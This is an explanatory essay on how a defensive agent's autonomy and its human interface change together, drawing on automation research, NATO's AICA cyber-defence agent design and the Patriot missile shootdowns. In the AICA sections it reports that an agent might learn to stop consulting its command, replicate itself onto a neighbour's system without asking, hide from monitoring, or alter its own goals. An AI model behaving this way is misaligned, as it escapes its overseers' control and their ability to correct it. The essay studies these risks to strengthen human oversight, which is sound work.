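# How an agent's autonomy and its human interface change together over the life of a defensive system

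## What it means for autonomy and interface to change together

A defensive system detects attacks on something it protects and acts against them. Examples include the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries and software that guards a computer network. Such systems often stay in service for years, and in that time their owners may let them do more without asking. This changes the work of the people who supervise them, and the displays, controls and training those people need. A NATO workshop recommended in 2017 that designers of cyber-defence agents develop autonomy and the human interface together. This doesn't happen automatically, because widening an agent's permissions can take one line of configuration, while adding an alarm, writing a procedure and training a night shift can take months.

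### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital buys a defensive agent, which is software that detects threats to a system and can act against them. The agent's main measure is isolation, which cuts an infected machine off from the network so that malware cannot spread from it. Isolation can also disrupt the hospital's work. A reception desk can manage for an hour without its computer, but a ward that uses its computer to look up drug doses may not. The hospital's security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch its networks and respond to attacks, has one analyst on duty at night.

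For the first year, the agent only recommends isolating a machine, and the analyst does it with a separate tool. Her interface must show which machine the agent suspects, on what evidence, and what the machine is for. It must also let her record when a recommendation was wrong and why, because those entries add to the agent's track record, which is the log of how its past actions turned out and under what conditions. Only the malware's speed limits how long she can take. If it needs twenty minutes to reach the next ward, she has twenty minutes to isolate the machine, which stays connected until she does.

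In the second year the agent isolates machines itself, but only after she approves. Besides the evidence, she must now see exactly what the agent will do, which services will stop, and how long the request has been waiting. She also needs to be able to refuse, or to approve something narrower, such as blocking file sharing while leaving the drug records within reach. The twenty minutes still apply, but a queue can use them up. If thirty requests arrive together and each takes her a minute, she will get to the last ten too late.

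In the third year the agent warns her before isolating a machine, waits sixty seconds and goes ahead unless she stops it. In that time she has to notice the warning, understand it and decide. The warning has to reach her when she is away from her desk and start with what the machine is for, since she has no time to look that up. She needs one button that stops the single action and another that halts all isolations, in case the agent is wrongly isolating machines across the hospital. She also needs a list of what the agent did while she was busy and a quick way to reconnect a machine.

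The agent may be no better at finding malware in the third year than in the first. The hospital has changed only who must act for an isolation to go ahead, and that change alone made the previous year's screen inadequate.

### Levels of autonomy, loops and interfaces

An agent's level of autonomy is how much it may decide and do without a person, set separately for each kind of action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the standard breakdown. It distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the four can be at different levels in the same system.

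In the hospital, the agent collects and analyses network data automatically from the first day. When it moves from recommending actions to acting on approval, implementation becomes automatic, but the analyst still chooses what to do. When a sixty-second warning replaces approval, the agent makes the choice and the analyst can only overrule it. A single scale from "manual" to "autonomous" would show these as two similar steps up, though the first saves the analyst some typing and the second means an isolation goes ahead unless she stops it.

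Parasuraman and his co-authors say designers should judge a proposed level of automation first by how it affects human performance, and then by criteria such as the automation's reliability and how serious the consequences of its decisions and actions could be. Those consequences vary between actions, which is a good reason to set the level for each action separately. The hospital might let its agent isolate reception computers after a sixty-second warning, but only let it recommend isolating the server behind the infusion pumps.

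Three terms describe the person's role in the agent's decisions. With a person in the loop, the agent acts only after that person approves, as in the hospital's second year. With a person on the loop, the agent acts unless the person stops it, as in the third year. With people out of the loop, the agent acts and they learn of it afterwards, if at all. These terms describe formal arrangements, which may not match practice. For example, an analyst assigned to be on the loop is effectively out of it if they spend the whole sixty seconds on the telephone.

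The interface is the displays, alerts, controls and procedures through which people follow and direct the agent. The definition includes procedures because some of the most important parts of an interface never appear on a screen, such as the rule for what happens when nobody answers a request from the agent. Even if the screen looks the same, the analyst is in the loop if an unanswered request lapses and on the loop if it goes ahead.

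### Slow change and fast switching

The hospital's changes came a year apart. People made each change after reviewing a track record, and the new level stayed until they changed it again. Adaptive automation switches level during use, from minute to minute. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms and flight decks, describes an experiment by Chu and Rouse in which a computer took over decisions when the operator fell behind. If the operator was controlling by hand, the computer stepped in once one other task was waiting. If an autopilot was in control, it stepped in once three were waiting.

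Such a system needs a rule about who may switch the level. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* lists the options as the operator, the computer, or both, with each suggesting changes for the other to approve. A hospital agent would be adaptive in this sense if it switched from asking for approval to giving the sixty-second warning whenever ten requests were waiting.

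Fast switching adjusts the agent's autonomy to the current workload, while slow change adjusts it in response to evidence about the agent. Deciding which levels the agent may switch between is a slow change, so it should rest on the agent's record. Slow change leaves time to redesign the screen and retrain the staff beforehand. Under fast switching, the same screen has to serve every level, and the operator has to know at each moment which one is in force. Bainbridge compares not knowing this to working in a human team where nobody has clearly allocated responsibility.

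### Trust and calibrated trust

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on the agent, not how reliable the agent is. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and in machines, further separates trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and factors other than trust also affect it. An analyst may trust the hospital's agent completely and still isolate machines by hand because the approval screen is slow. She may also let the agent act because she is overloaded, even though she has little faith in it. A log of her overrides is therefore poor evidence of how much she trusts the agent.

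Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability at a given task under current conditions. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them distrust, which can lead to disuse. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust varies with differences in capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and to changes over time. An analyst whose trust is highly specific might trust the agent on office computers but doubt it on scanners, and doubt it more in the week after an update.

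Lee and See sort the grounds for trust in automation into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A track record is direct evidence only of performance. Lee and See report that trust based on several grounds can be quite stable, while trust based on only one can be fragile. This is a reason for the interface to show the analyst how the agent reached a conclusion as well as how often it has been right.

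In *Trusted Partners*, a study of human-machine teams in the US military, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found that defence research had concentrated on building trust into the system through features such as transparency and reliability. It had given less attention to trust in the teams themselves. They consider such features necessary but not sufficient, because trust also depends on the person, past experience and the situation.

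### Four mismatches

A mismatch occurs when the autonomy granted to an agent does not fit what the interface lets people see and control, or what the agent's record supports. It also occurs when people's trust in the agent no longer matches that record. It helps to distinguish four forms because they need different repairs.

An agent can be given more autonomy before its interface can support it. The hospital introduces the sixty-second warning but keeps the old approval screen, where new items appear silently at the bottom of a list, so most isolations go ahead before the analyst sees them. Even if the agent is right every time, this is a fault, because nobody could have stopped it if it had been wrong. A better alarm or a longer delay would fix the problem.

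The opposite failure is to give an agent less autonomy than its record supports. The agent has made thousands of correct recommendations about reception computers, but the analyst still has to approve each one by hand, and one night ransomware spreads across a ward while a request waits for approval. Distrust is one possible cause. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. But a rule that nobody has revisited has the same effect, even if everyone in the SOC trusts the agent.

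Trust can also exceed what the agent's record supports. The analyst has watched the agent handle office computers well for a year, so she approves its first request to isolate the infusion-pump server after only a glance, although the agent has no history with such machines. The formal level of autonomy is still cautious because the agent needs her approval, but that approval no longer works as a check. Lee and See describe a case from shipping. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

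Finally, a change in the agent or its surroundings can make a good track record obsolete. For example, the vendor might replace the agent's detection software, or the hospital might open a radiology wing full of unfamiliar equipment, while the agent keeps the permissions it was granted for its past performance. This mismatch is probably the hardest to notice from inside the SOC, because the screen looks the same as before and the analyst's trust was well calibrated when she last had reason to think about it.

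### What supervision does to the supervisor

Bainbridge argues that the analyst will also change as the agent's permissions grow. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Both jobs depend on abilities that people keep up by doing the work the machine now does.

She argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge also deteriorates, because people retrieve quickly what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator in control also has a mental picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to form it. Operators of automated plants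 take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Automation has therefore removed the practice they need for these rare interventions.

Watching the system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

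Bainbridge's examples come from process plants and aircraft, and not all of them carry over to a SOC. Adjusting a valve by hand takes fine timing that has no close counterpart in isolating a computer, but both jobs involve diagnosis. In the first year the hospital's analyst investigated every suspect machine, and by the third she may go weeks without investigating any. Bainbridge also noted a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An analyst hired in the hospital's third year would be in the same position as those later generations.

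People who have been supervising automation are slower and less able when they have to take over from it. Researchers call this loss of performance the out-of-the-loop problem. The term describes the operator's state, so it can apply even to someone who is on the loop according to procedure. The US Federal Aviation Administration treats the problem as a design matter and requires in its guidance that users have an active role through meaningful tasks at any level of automation, on the ground that nobody can stay aware of a system's state passively.

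Automation bias is a separate weakness, the tendency to defer to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. Complacency, a related weakness, is a failure to check. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a run of correct operation and linked each weakness to a different kind of error. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, as when the agent asks to isolate a healthy machine and the analyst agrees, while missing advice exposes complacency, as when the agent overlooks an infected machine and the analyst does too. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A lone night analyst has such competing tasks for much of her shift.

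More automation does not always reduce an operator's awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which automating the choice between options lowered workload and raised situation awareness (people's grasp of what is going on), but improved performance only slightly. Results were worse when the person and the computer generated the options together than when either did so alone. How far such results apply outside the laboratory is in dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with a fellow researcher that models of levels of automation may not describe how those operators behave, and that research should move towards real operating environments. A hospital would do better to test its own analysts on the screens they use than to choose a level of automation from a published scale.

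Bainbridge's remedies are mostly forms of practice. Operators can take manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, train on a simulator. The training should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The hospital could put its agent back to recommending for one shift a week. For failures that unfold within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wrote that even an operator's up-to-date picture of the plant would be useless, and reliable automatic response is necessary. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the process. The same reasoning applies to malware that spreads faster than an analyst can read a warning, so some isolations will have to happen without the analyst. The analyst would then be needed only for unusual cases, and Bainbridge suspected that the most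 successful automated systems, which rarely need operators to intervene, might require the greatest investment in operator training.

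## The NATO proposal for cyber-defence agents

The recommendation to develop autonomy and interface together comes from a workshop that a NATO research group, IST-152, held in Prague in October 2017. The group was studying software agents that could patrol a military network and fight malware faster than people can react. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, April 2018) reports the results. Benoit LeBlanc, Paul Losiewicz and Sylvain Hourlier wrote its section on how agents and human operators should work together.

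### The problem and the seven steps

The NATO proposal deals with agents whose operators cannot always reach them. A battlefield link may carry very little data, or a unit may be under emissions control, which restricts radio transmissions so that the enemy cannot detect them. An agent's request may therefore never reach its operator, whereas the hospital analyst who fails to answer a request is busy or away from her desk.

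LeBlanc and his co-authors propose using autonomy to make up for the missing communication. Operators near the agent and far from it must still know enough to run the battle and keep the network secure. The group therefore wants the agent's autonomy to vary with the emissions restrictions in force. This is fast switching, driven by the state of the radio link instead of the operator's workload.

They lay out a research programme in seven steps:

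1. State the problem and the goals.
2. Choose a formal notation for describing the problem. They suggest two established kinds of diagram from software and database design.
3. Pick a tactical context, so that the work starts from procedures that cyber operators already follow.
4. Find a method for managing people's mental resources when communication is scarce.
5. Decide how to represent the information that people and agents exchange.
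6. Develop the agent and the interface together.
7. Train both the agents and the operators, and repeat the training as the design changes.

The authors say their strongest insight belongs to the fifth step. A display can show only what the link can carry, so designers have to work out the minimum that each operator and each agent needs to know. The authors thought designers could derive this minimum from a mission's procedures, but would then have to check it in detailed simulations and real exercises.

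### Four levels of shared work

The proposal's fourth step uses a "cognitive resource management model" that began in cockpit design. The model builds on four ways people save mental effort: anticipating, turning tasks into routines, applying ready-made schemes and delegating. Thales, a French defence company, had already implemented and tested it in a demonstration cockpit.

LeBlanc and his co-authors call this model the most controversial part of their process. It matches software processes to processes in a human mind, and they concede that at the lower levels the match is only an analogy. The cockpit work also concerned individual pilots. LeBlanc's team considers extending the model to groups of people and agents a logical step, but reports no trial of this.

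The model divides an agent's actions into four levels. An agent defending the onboard computers of an armoured vehicle under radio silence can illustrate how they differ.

Reflexes are at the base, and the agent carries them out entirely by itself. It may not even report them, and the NATO proposal presumes that the operator cannot override them. In the vehicle, a reflex might be to block any program that starts scanning the other computers on board. The operator may not see this happen, so they need to learn beforehand which reflexes the agent has and what triggers each one. Most of the interface for a reflex is therefore training and documentation.

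The agent also has routines, one level above its reflexes, that it runs when someone orders it to. The order can travel one way, so the vehicle need not transmit a reply. If no order arrives, the agent uses its own sensors and follows a default that people set in advance, such as restoring a damaged navigation file from a backup. The operator must know every default and can override it when communications allow. The operator may therefore be in the loop for a routine while orders are getting through, and out of the loop for the same routine an hour later, when they are not. A useful display would show whether the operator is in the loop and how long ago the last contact took place.

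At the next level, shared decision schemes, the agent reaches a point where it must wait for outside information because its own sensors are not enough and it has no default action. The proposal's example is a missile aimed beyond the horizon, which needs targeting data from a satellite. Similarly, the vehicle's agent might have to wait for headquarters to confirm that a suspicious software update is fake before removing it. The operator needs to know the procedure and which piece of information is missing. An operator who supplies that information can stop the action by withholding it. But the agent can wait indefinitely if the link is down, so this arrangement suits actions for which a mistake would do more harm than a delay.

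Delegation is at the top. The agent reports that it cannot do a task and passes it to another agent or to a person. The operator has to know which alternatives are available and be ready to do the task themselves. Bainbridge's warning about takeovers applies here because the operator receives the task after the software has failed at it.

Unlike on most autonomy scales, the agent has the most freedom at the lowest level. A unit that came to trust its agent might move an action down from a shared scheme to a routine, and later to a reflex. Each move would shift some information from the operator's live display to their training. However, the model has no rule for making such moves. It ties human involvement to current radio restrictions, regardless of how well the agent has performed.

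### Two sentences on co-evolution

LeBlanc and his co-authors recommend designing and developing the agent's autonomy iteratively, together with the interface that supports it. They say this work includes modelling, simulation and prototype testing long before the system reaches operational test and evaluation, the trials of a military system under realistic conditions.

Both sentences are about development and do not cover who should revise the interface if a commander widens the agent's permissions in its fifth year of use. Extending the idea to a system's years of service needs its own justification.

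The best argument for taking that step comes from the proposal's remarks on simulation. According to the proposal, developers can model an agent on its own fairly easily because they constrain its behaviour when they build it. Agents and people together are harder to model because every part of the system adapts, including the people, and the combination may behave in ways nobody anticipated. If simulation cannot predict how a crew will use an agent after two years, designers will have to learn this from crews who have used one that long.

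The agent may also adapt in unwelcome ways. The same NATO group went on to design the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) for vehicles, ships and drones. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (2018, revised September 2019), Kott, Théron and colleagues describe an agent that learns from the results of its actions. They warn that it might learn that requests to its command node are generally fruitless and stop making them. People would then be out of the loop even though nobody had decided to remove them. Operators would see only a fall in the number of requests, which they could easily mistake for a quiet period. A chart comparing the agent's requests for help with the number of incidents it has handled would expose the change, but designers might not think to include one until they had seen the problem in service.

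The main argument against continual change is that it complicates certification. Testers approve a particular agent with a particular interface, and a change to either one puts an untested combination into use. Kott and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for the agent. Training changes it, so they call for new ways to certify and validate it. At the workshop, Thomas and Drašar also expected intelligent systems to be hard to accredit. They doubted whether agents on unreliable links would always be worth the extra training, revised procedures and certification.

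Some agents are also hard to extend. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, that many experimental defence agents learn by trial and error in a simulator and have a fixed set of possible actions. Giving such an agent a new kind of action means altering its architecture and retraining it. The retrained agent is in important respects a new one, so its predecessor's track record may be of little use in predicting how it will perform.

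Kott and colleagues describe three ways to handle learning during a mission. The agent can learn nothing, gather information without changing its behaviour, or change as it goes. The second option is a possible compromise, because the approved design stays fixed while evidence builds up for the next version. Developers could then update the agent, the interface and the training together, retest them, and leave them alone until the next release. The drawback is that enemy malware might evolve several times between releases, and its rapid evolution was the group's reason for wanting a learning agent.

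The group's own roadmap, which LeBlanc and Losiewicz helped write, fits poorly with the workshop's recommendation. The first phase lasts about two years and covers planning and carrying out actions. The second lasts about three years and covers adaptive learning. Human interaction appears only in the third phase, alongside cooperation between agents, stealth and trustworthiness. On this timetable, developers would work on the agent for some five years before giving much attention to the people who supervise it.

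### When command does not answer

The AICA design has five main functions. The agent senses the state of the system it defends, plans and selects actions, carries them out, collaborates with other agents or people, and learns. Kott and colleagues require that a human controller be able to observe, direct and modify the agent's actions "when a need arises and circumstances permit". On request, the agent must also report data that the controller can use to judge how trustworthy it is.

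The design includes a procedure for consulting command. Suppose the agent has put a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated space where the program can do no harm. The agent asks command whether to delete it. If the agent receives an authenticated order, it checks whether it can carry the order out, then replies that it will or explains why it cannot. Afterwards it reports the result. If command does not reply, the agent decides for itself.

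An agent may wait only seconds for instructions before acting without them. In a scenario appended to the design, an agent on a small battlefield device detects suspicious activity and asks command for instructions a fraction of a second later. After three seconds without a reply, it consults two neighbouring agents. At twelve seconds, still without an answer, it diverts the malware into a honeypot, a decoy system where it can watch the attacker. At 23 seconds, one neighbour replies with an invalid signature. The agent concludes that this neighbour is compromised, quarantines the neighbour's software and, just after 28 seconds, overwrites it with a copy of itself.

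The scenario's timings are explicitly illustrative, but they give command less than twelve seconds to answer the first question. When no answer comes, the agent chooses a measure that lets it keep observing, because it is unsure that it has really found malware. It is much less cautious with its neighbour, whose software it replaces because of a bad signature, without asking anyone.

Kott and colleagues also discuss a semi-autonomous version that would defer to a human analyst whenever its confidence was low or moderate. This requires a working link to the analyst. If the link fails when the agent needs to defer, its next action depends on what people authorized beforehand. For instance, they might allow it to divert malware after twelve seconds without a response, but never to overwrite another agent, however long it waits.

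### Supervision at machine speed

Alexander Kott, who co-chaired the Prague workshop, later became more sceptical of human intervention. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) concludes that pairing the agent with a person who steps in when needed is unlikely to work well.

Kott compares the agent to a self-driving car. When a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road, the passenger must either grab the wheel or let the car take evasive action. The passenger has driven less since buying the car and is probably less alert than the software, so it is usually better to let the car act. Kott thinks human intervention is even less likely to help in cyber-defence, because cars were designed for human drivers, while events on a network are too numerous and too brief for people to follow.

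This argument from analogy is more convincing for some actions than for others. Nobody can usefully intervene in a decision that takes half a second, but restoring a damaged system may take hours, and a decision to delete important software can sometimes wait for a phone call. The workshop's model allows for this difference by reserving reflexes for actions with no human involvement. Kott also allows for outside help when the agent can't handle the malware, and asks for a clear protocol for handing responsibility to a remote centre and back.

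Kott moves ordinary human supervision to before and after the agent acts. Developers set the agent's goals, choose its decision rules and training data, and test its behaviour. Once it is in service, supervisors watch what it does and, if they dislike it, can change its goals, criteria or constraints, or give it more examples to learn from, while it runs. Kott expects users to trust the agent only gradually, as they watch it over many events and work out what it did and why. Designers can help by having the agent report its actions, the information it used and how it reached its decisions.

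The resulting interface is more like an archive and a settings editor than a control panel. Supervisors need to replay an incident and see what the agent detected, which options it considered and what the chosen action did to the system. Before changing a constraint, they should be able to test the new version on past incidents, because a mistake would affect every later decision the constraint governs.

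Monitoring AICA also conflicts with its need for stealth. The agent has to hide from malware that would try to destroy it, and any message it sends could reveal it. Its supervisors therefore see least of it when it most needs to act alone. As a partial remedy, the reference architecture has agents store a compressed record of attacks and outcomes and upload it when they return to a safer environment. Supervisors would then judge whether to trust an agent largely by reviewing incidents afterwards. Because they would be relying on the agent's own record, they would also want independent logs from the machines it defends.

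Kott and colleagues leave open whether the agent should be able to learn changes to its own goals. If it could, supervisors would have to monitor those goals for changes, even though they are supposed to control the agent by setting them.

### The interface as the means of control

In *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Wettstein (2025) argues that interfaces are the main technical mechanism for tracing, overseeing and controlling autonomous cyber operations, and that designers should tailor them to the degree of autonomy. He writes about offensive operations, in which people choose the target and usually the timing. A defensive agent has to respond when the attacker chooses, so its supervisors have less time to prepare.

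Wettstein built three interfaces, one each for a person in, on and out of the loop, and connected them to autonomous agents in CybORG, a simulator for cyber operations. He offers them as a proof of concept that the same autonomous system can run at different levels of autonomy. This suggests that, during a system's long service life, an organisation could prepare the next interface and train people on it before granting the agents the permissions that require it.

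A working interface does not yet ensure good supervision on a real network. Dotterrer and colleagues note that simulators such as CybORG do not yet capture the complexity of operational networks. These simulators often assume complete information, whereas real defenders work with partial, noisy and delayed data. A display that is easy to read in the simulator could be much harder to use when half its entries are missing or out of date.

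Dotterrer and colleagues see this problem as part of a "control deficit", the growing gap between what AI agents can do in cyber operations and people's means of using them responsibly. They trace the deficit to four connected causes. Technical weaknesses make operators reluctant to trust agents. Organisations therefore delay deployment and don't gain the experience they need to write good rules. Weak rules leave attackers free to exploit the same technology, which pressures defenders to deploy agents before the technical weaknesses are fixed. The paper presents this loop as the judgement of four researchers, based on a literature review, three months of weekly discussions and consultation with other experts. The account is plausible, but the paper does not measure how strongly each cause affects the next.

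Kott's account of trust doesn't explain how the loop starts. People are supposed to gain confidence by watching the agent work, but someone must first trust it enough to let it work. An organisation can begin with recommendations, as the hospital did, and build a record of the agent's judgement without letting it act. That record would show how often the agent was right about malware, but much less about whether it can isolate a machine without breaking something else. People can learn that only by letting the agent act where a mistake would do little harm.

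Even then, people cannot check everything. Dotterrer and colleagues, writing about offensive teams of people and agents, observe that verifying every action loses the agent's speed, while checking too rarely lets errors build up unnoticed. They suggest that agents flag low-confidence decisions, though they regard the right amount of oversight as an unsolved design problem. Flagging would miss cases where an agent is confident but wrong, so supervisors would also need to review a sample of the unflagged decisions.

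More explanation will not necessarily make that review easier. Research that Dotterrer and colleagues cite suggests that too much can overload operators in high-risk work. Explanations help most when they bear on a decision the operator must make, include the agent's confidence, and arrive through the channels the team already uses. For instance, SOC analysts who coordinate by chat on the night shift may overlook a careful explanation on a separate dashboard.

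## Patriot missile batteries since 1984

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has been in service since January 1984. Since then, the Army has changed what it shoots at, how far crews let it act by itself and how much they trust it. Much of the public account comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. The Army had his laboratory study the system after Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Hawley knows the facts unusually well, but he also has a stake in the explanation because he had warned about the Army's use of automation eleven years earlier.

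### Two modes with little between them

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a van, called the engagement control station, where two operators watch the air picture. The software assembles radar returns into tracks, each meant to represent one object in the sky. It classifies each track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or another type of object by its flight profile, point of origin and similar features, then displays it as a symbol. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

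In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop and must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the operator is on the loop and can only stop shots. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight and the software classifies the tracks, so even an operator with full authority over the shot starts from the computer's label for the target.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley (2017, *Patriot Wars*) that they had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a US system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle alone. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a nuclear war, when people would accept very high risks. But Patriot works lower down, in more crowded and ambiguous airspace, where its software is much more likely to misclassify objects.

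Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode was almost all-or-nothing. It had few of what he calls "decision leverage points", places where operators can influence how the software handles an engagement in progress. Crews could veto a shot, but otherwise they mostly had to either hand the whole process to the software or run it themselves. One intermediate control might require stronger evidence that a track is a missile whenever friendly aircraft are nearby.

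When the Army fielded Patriot, its guidance told units not to use automatic mode. Some people in the Army had wanted it as the normal way to operate, but studies that Hawley worked on supported the opposite view because the software was unreliable against ordinary aircraft in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army kept the mode because it was already available and might help in some Cold War emergencies. The 1984 guidance kept autonomy low and reflected limited trust, which suited the few controls crews had.

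In *Machine Failing*, an article on how software procurement contributes to military accidents, Ding quotes Hawley's recollection of an early Patriot interface on which an insect could change the settings by landing on it. Hawley says the Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent so much money on it.

### Scuds in 1991

Starting in 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. These engagements are too fast and complex for an operator to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic mode when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel during the 1991 Gulf War. They had good reason to grant the system more autonomy, but the mode gave them few options between delegating an engagement fully and vetoing it.

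How well this worked is in dispute. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air-defence systems, reports that official statistics credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the figure below 9 per cent. Part of the gap came from the definition of success. Officials counted an interception when a Patriot came within lethal range of a Scud and its fuse went off, whether or not the Scud was destroyed. A track record depends on how outcomes are counted, and the people who wrote this rule also wanted the system to look good. The dispute lasted for years, and *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews its technical side at length.

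One undisputed failure came in the last days of the war, when a Patriot battery did not intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators blamed a software timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. According to Ding, specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction, but nobody hurried to install it because the developers wrongly doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. A clock showing the hours since the last restart, with a rule about when to restart, might have been enough until the correction arrived.

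Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in automatic mode, caused by errors in classifying and identifying tracks. None ended in a shootdown. The Army left the war very pleased with Patriot, and Hawley says this confidence led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in automatic mode.

### Twelve years of growing trust

In 1992 Hawley was working on a project for the air-defence community at Fort Bliss, Texas, the home of the air-defence school. He wrote a working paper on what researchers knew about people and automation, and urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode. He says his advice had no effect.

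*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how the Patriot organisation's culture came to emphasise "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for accounting for soldiers' abilities and limits when developing equipment.) A series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers looked for technical fixes but did not fully correct the problem. Warnings about it did not reach operator training or battle procedures, so crews went on believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

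The Army also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews, although Bainbridge had warned that operators who must step in when automation fails need more skill, not less. Hawley says that the operator's job changed gradually because each upgrade automated only a little more, so no single upgrade forced anyone to redesign the job.

The Army's human-factors specialists also missed the problem, and Hawley includes his profession in the criticism. They kept checking controls, displays and symbols, and giving users opinion questionnaires, much as they had when Patriot was only a step beyond its manual predecessor. An interface can pass such checks because every symbol is easy to read, yet give operators no help in judging whether a symbol is correct. When tests did reveal problems with human performance, officials often called them training issues that someone could fix later, but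 usually no one did.

By 2003, the Army had reversed its cautious guidance of 1984, and crews routinely used automatic mode. They trusted it much more than before but had few additional ways to influence it.

### The British Tornado

In March 2003, during the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Such a missile would have threatened the battery itself, so the rules allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defence.

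Bode and Watts quote the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the accident. The battery sent the Tornado an electronic identification request, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew launched. British investigators listed those criteria among the causes, along with the crew's training and firing doctrine, the identification procedures, and the condition of the Tornado's identification equipment.

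The criteria were broad because the Army had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, not on those that Iraq was known to have. Bode and Watts explain that a system that accepts only a narrow range of speeds and angles as signs of a missile may ignore a real one that flies a little slower than expected, while a wider range misses fewer missiles but mistakes more aircraft for them. The right setting therefore depends on which weapons the enemy has and how many friendly aircraft are nearby, and both can change from one war to the next.

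The crew had about a minute to decide according to the British summary, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley's 2007 report. A minute might have allowed an experienced operator to query the track or call another unit. But the officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training, and according to the British summary, Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. With that training, requiring approval for the shot might not have changed the outcome.

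Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting him and fired on the battery. Nobody was hurt. Ding reports that pilots were already afraid to fly in airspace covered by Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. The pilots didn't use the operator's interface, but they had formed a less favourable view of the system than the Army had.

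### An order to get ready

According to Hawley, units began keeping their launchers on standby after the Tornado was shot down. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders wanted a second look before each shot, and the automatic mode had no good way to allow one, so they used the launchers' standby setting to control permission to fire. "Ready" then meant both that a launcher was prepared and that the software was allowed to use it.

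On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. Ding describes how this could happen when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. At the battalion command post, the tactical director saw a reported missile and told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for a possible shot.

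The batteries below were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which allowed the software to fire on its own. It had classified a track as a ballistic missile, so it launched as soon as a launcher became ready. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or, under pressure, forgot what the order would do.

There was no ballistic missile to hit. The interceptor was a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it approaches its target and destroys the target by colliding with it. The seeker found a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and the collision killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

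Keeping launchers on standby had in effect put people back in the loop, although the official mode had not changed. One order then put them on the loop, with seconds to intervene, and there is no sign that the person who gave it understood this. Bainbridge had warned twenty years earlier about operators who do not know which mode is in force. In this case the knowledge was also split, because the order came from the battalion while the automatic setting was in force at the batteries. The tactical director needed to see the order and the setting together, ideally as a plain warning that readying a launcher would fire it.

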